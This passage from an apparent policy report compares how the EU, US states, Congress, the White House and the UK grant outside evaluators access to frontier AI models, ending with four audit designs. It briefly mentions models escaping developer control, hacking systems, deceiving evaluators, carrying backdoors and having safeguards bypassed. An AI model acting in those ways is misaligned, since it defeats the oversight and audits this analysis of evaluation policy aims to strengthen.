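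Article 40 would still need considerable changes to work for AI models. It gives access to data a platform already holds, but no right to run new tests, query a helpful-only version of a model or examine its weights. It would help with a chatbot only if the Commission had designated the chatbot, or the platform containing it, as very large. An artist like Southen, who isn't affiliated with a research organisation, couldn't apply for internal data.

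The coordinator also has to judge whether a claim of secrecy is justified, which is hard when the harm depends on combining several pieces of information. A coordinator may be able to tell whether a spreadsheet contains customers' names, but not whether 60,000 log-probabilities would help a competitor copy a model. The AI Office, with advice from the scientific panel, would be better able to judge this.

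Vetting and objections can also take months, and developers often replace a model within that time. An AI version of Article 40 should therefore require the developer to keep the requested version available from the day it receives the request until the researchers finish testing it.

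## Access rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

Illinois is the only US state with a law that will require leading AI developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. California and New York only require them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The US and UK governments also test unreleased models, but only with the developers' agreement.

### What the state laws require

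California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes their approach to using outside assessors. They must also publish a report on each new model, which includes third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

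A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so, but it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it falsely claimed an outside test. The developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it has to describe and justify the removal as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. The final law has no audit requirement, as the law firm Crowell & Moring confirms in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

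Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Like California's law, it requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have followed their frameworks. A company that first meets the size threshold on 1 March 2028 would have 90 days, until 30 May, before the duty applied.

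The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary to complete the audit", including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). This access is much firmer than what evaluators get through a company's goodwill, but it is only for an auditor the developer has hired. "Materials" also seems to mean documents and records, so an auditor who wanted to send 30,000 queries to a helpful-only model would have to argue that the answers were necessary to check a specific promise in the framework.

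The wording of the framework therefore matters a great deal. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that answers more than 10 of 100 test questions about building weapons, and another promises to "take the results into account". Each then releases a model that answers 40. The first has broken its framework, but the second can probably show that it complied, because it only had to consider the results. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the audits as a check on companies' "own standards", so a company that expects an audit has a reason to make its standards vaguer.

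The Illinois law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause mass casualties or escaping its developer's control. An auditor could comply fully with the law without noticing that a benefits tool refers more foreign-born applicants for fraud checks.

An evaluator who is refused access can't enforce these laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law expressly bars private lawsuits, as the Illinois law does. California's law doesn't expressly bar them, but it leaves civil penalties to the attorney general.

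### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered" audits from that date. A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems and is needed to comply with state law.

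Registration doesn't give an auditor any access, and a separate law has to require the audit. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the new register alone won't lead to audits of OpenAI or Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. The register is also due a year after the first Illinois audits.

SB 813 originally proposed voluntary testing panels. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit that backed the bill, was still working out what legal protection companies should get for taking part. Such protection would give companies a reason to volunteer, but it could also weaken an injured person's claim if a verifier had missed the fault.

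The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they could give California its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. That worry is reasonable for a company that may need audits in several states, but work on the national and international standards has been slow. OpenAI supported the laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

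### Proposals in Congress

*Center for Democracy and Technology's Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a September survey by the Washington non-profit group, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The most ambitious federal bill is the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

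The draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits every six months, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, though they could still regulate AI use. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the audit requirement a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea.

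The exchange could help or harm independent evaluation. Developers across the country would face audits four times in two years instead of twice. But the freeze would probably cover the Illinois law, and states that wanted to give evaluators stronger rights to access models would have to wait. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the draft by early December. If it doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

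A bipartisan bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers to disclose information about their models, much as California does. OpenAI has published a plan for a federal framework with third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably means the government would buy only from developers that met the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties in the plan have to be carried out in sequence, though they are presented as a list, and that OpenAI leaves out the steps that have to come first. For example, an agency can't refuse to buy a model for failing its audit until someone has decided what counts as failing.

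### What the White House Accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the two-page text. Each company promised:

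1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. a partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

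Under the Accord, the company chooses its outside auditor or evaluator and needs only one. The Accord doesn't specify what the auditor or evaluator may see, how long the assessment lasts or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the signatories' boards would independently review what the auditors wrote (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*). Companies don't have to publish the reports, although the signatories expect the controls and audits to give the public confidence.

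The words "as intended" also narrow the assessment. If a company designs a filter to stop 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it stops 80%, the control works as intended. An evaluator might think 80% is far too low, but the Accord doesn't require the company to let anyone assess whether the target is high enough.

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could still pursue a signatory that falsely advertised an audit, but probably not one that hired an undemanding auditor.

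Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would do so. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force may be the committee he meant. The Accord gives no such body the power to order an assessment or replace an auditor.

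In September 2023, eight companies promised President Biden that they would carry out internal and external security testing before releasing their systems (White House (2023)). The 2026 Accord sets no such deadline for the external assessment, so a company could release a model first and have its controls checked afterwards. The Accord does add the board committee, to which an evaluator can send a finding that managers would prefer to ignore, as in OpenAI's pilot with Transluce.

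### The auditors' criticism

Auditors have criticised the Accord for leaving the third promise so open-ended. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, and a firm could be paid to judge controls it had helped a company design.

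Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it customers. Her description of the gap is still correct, as the Accord's text shows. Her proposed remedies need more caution. They are minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and methods, outside checks on the assessors' quality and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Disclosure would help whoever does the assessment, but accreditation favours firms that already have it, and a small research group that is good at catching deceptive models might not be accredited.

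Desai accepts that neither auditing firms nor technical evaluators are qualified to judge the whole system alone. She argues that auditing firms know how to check controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave. She mentions one promising combination, a new service that pairs a SOC 2 report with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A company could meet the Accord with only one of these specialists, because the text calls for an auditor "or" an evaluator.

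### How the US government tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading models for the US government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier, according to longform.social's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). The training company AI CERTs reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, in classified and unclassified settings, and that some developers still refuse to share their weights.

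The agreements don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which versions of a model CAISI receives, how long it has to test them or whether a company can delay a report. CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute did jointly publish results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but those reports don't show what would happen if a developer objected to publication.

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. It published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

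An executive order of June 2026 added a second route, under which the government may examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). The order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Fortune, 2026). Testers who found that a model was unusually good at attacking power grids could warn the company, but the order wouldn't let them stop the release.

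The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered", and the method may be classified. The White House didn't publish the testing framework, its thresholds or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the models, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing (Fortune (2026)). It is sensible to keep a test question secret if it concerns a real weakness in a power grid, but secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold that decides whether a model is tested, because a small developer can't prepare for a rule it isn't allowed to read.

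Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the results of their red-teaming. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order didn't give outside evaluators access, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Federal law protects trade secrets that companies share with government agencies. Officials who disclose them without legal authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, and agencies may withhold them when answering public records requests. A developer therefore has less reason to fear a leak from CAISI than from a small non-profit group, but the same rules can keep the public from learning of an alarming result.

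### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not determine regulation. The institute doesn't appear to have since gained statutory power to make a developer hand over a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on agreements with developers. The UK government has published some general ones, including a July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. The memorandum promises closer sharing of technical information with the institute, but it is not legally binding, so OpenAI could end the arrangement without breaking the law. More detailed terms, such as how many queries the institute may send or who approves a report, don't appear to be public.

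This arrangement limits what readers can learn from the institute's publications. In May 2024, the institute published tests of five leading models, including how easily users could get past their safeguards, but identified the models only by colour. Readers learned that all five were vulnerable, but a hospital choosing between them couldn't tell which to avoid.

UK regulators with narrower responsibilities have stronger powers than the AI Security Institute. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand documents and inspect how a company processes personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online service to run a test and share the results, but only if the Online Safety Act covers the service. The Act covers some chatbots but not others. If the university team suspected that a benefits tool in the UK mishandled applicants'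 data, the team would do better to complain to the Information Commissioner's Office than to the AI Security Institute.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also allows ministers to make rules giving researchers access to information from online services for research into online safety. Like the EU's Digital Services Act, these rules wouldn't give researchers a right to query an unreleased model.

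### Testing the models that federal agencies buy

The US government can write access into its purchase contracts. The standard federal terms for commercial products and services already let an agency inspect or test whatever the seller presents for acceptance and make the seller fix anything that doesn't conform to the contract. An agency buying the benefits tool could test it on the 2,000 pairs of applications before accepting it. As with the city's purchase, the result would help only if the contract limited the gap between groups.

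The right covers what the agency bought, so an agency that pays for API access can test the API but has no claim under these terms to the weights or a helpful-only version of the model.

Instructions from the White House budget office in April 2025 go further for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets federal benefits, by requiring agencies to test systems before using them. Agencies that can't get the source code, model or data may use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the answers. A companion memorandum directs agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate a system regularly. These instructions bind agencies, not vendors, so the memorandum gives an agency no extra rights if its contract omits those terms.

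Another executive order, from July 2025, tells agencies checking whether a language model is politically neutral to avoid demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data where practicable. Vendors may offer system prompts and evaluation results instead. This is a sensible compromise for testing political bias, since the bias would show up in the model's answers. It would be a poor way to look for a backdoor in a model that handles military plans, because the backdoor might not show up in the answers tested.

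Because OpenAI's federal agreement bans bypassing safeguards, an agency that wants to red-team the model should get written permission in its order. It should also ask for a fixed model version, a quota large enough for testing and the right to use an outside evaluator.

### Four designs for outside assessment

American and British practice offers four designs, some of which can be combined.

| | Disclosure only | Mandatory audit | Licensed private verifiers | Government testing |
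|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Illinois, from 2028 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405, if another law requires the audit | CAISI; UK AI Security Institute |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, from those the state accepts | The government does the work itself |
| Who pays | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The developer | Probably the developer | Taxpayers |
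| How secrets are kept | The developer edits its own report | The auditor reads unredacted files in confidence | Confidentiality agreements; a leak could cost the verifier its status | Agreements, classification and criminal penalties |
| How it can fail | The developer discloses that nobody tested the model | A weak framework passes | Verifiers compete to be lenient | The developer declines, or nobody sees the results |

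In three of the designs, the developer picks the evaluator and usually pays it. An experiment outside AI suggests how much this can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

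The effect might be smaller for AI, because a second measurement can expose a false pollution reading, while two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But the changes would be easy to apply to AI. A state with a register of auditors could assign one to each developer and collect the fee itself.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. These three risks provide a useful test of the four designs.

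Disclosure does badly on the first point, because the developer decides which risks to have tested. Mandatory audits do better only if the framework covers the right risks. Government testers can choose their own questions and may have classified knowledge of real threats, which private evaluators lack. But they see only the models developers submit, so a company could withhold the one that most needs testing.

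All the designs do poorly on everyday harms. The Illinois audits cover catastrophes, and the June 2026 order covers national security. New York City's 2021 law instead requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks it was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law and how many had no tool that it covered.

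The Illinois law could fail in the same way, because an audit requirement achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. But whether the Illinois law applies depends on revenue and computing power, which are easier to verify than how much a manager relied on a hiring score.

The risk of protecting companies is greatest with licensed verifiers if their approval also shields developers from lawsuits, because a verifier that wanted repeat business could then sell legal protection along with its opinion. The law could reduce this risk by withholding the protection when the developer chose the verifier or refused it access to something relevant.

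Illinois could fix several of these weaknesses before its first audits in 2028. It could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them, and pay the auditors from a fund that developers finance. It could also specify that "materials" include a helpful-only model and enough queries to test it, and require each auditor to publish what it asked for and didn't get. Developers would still keep their trade secrets under these rules.
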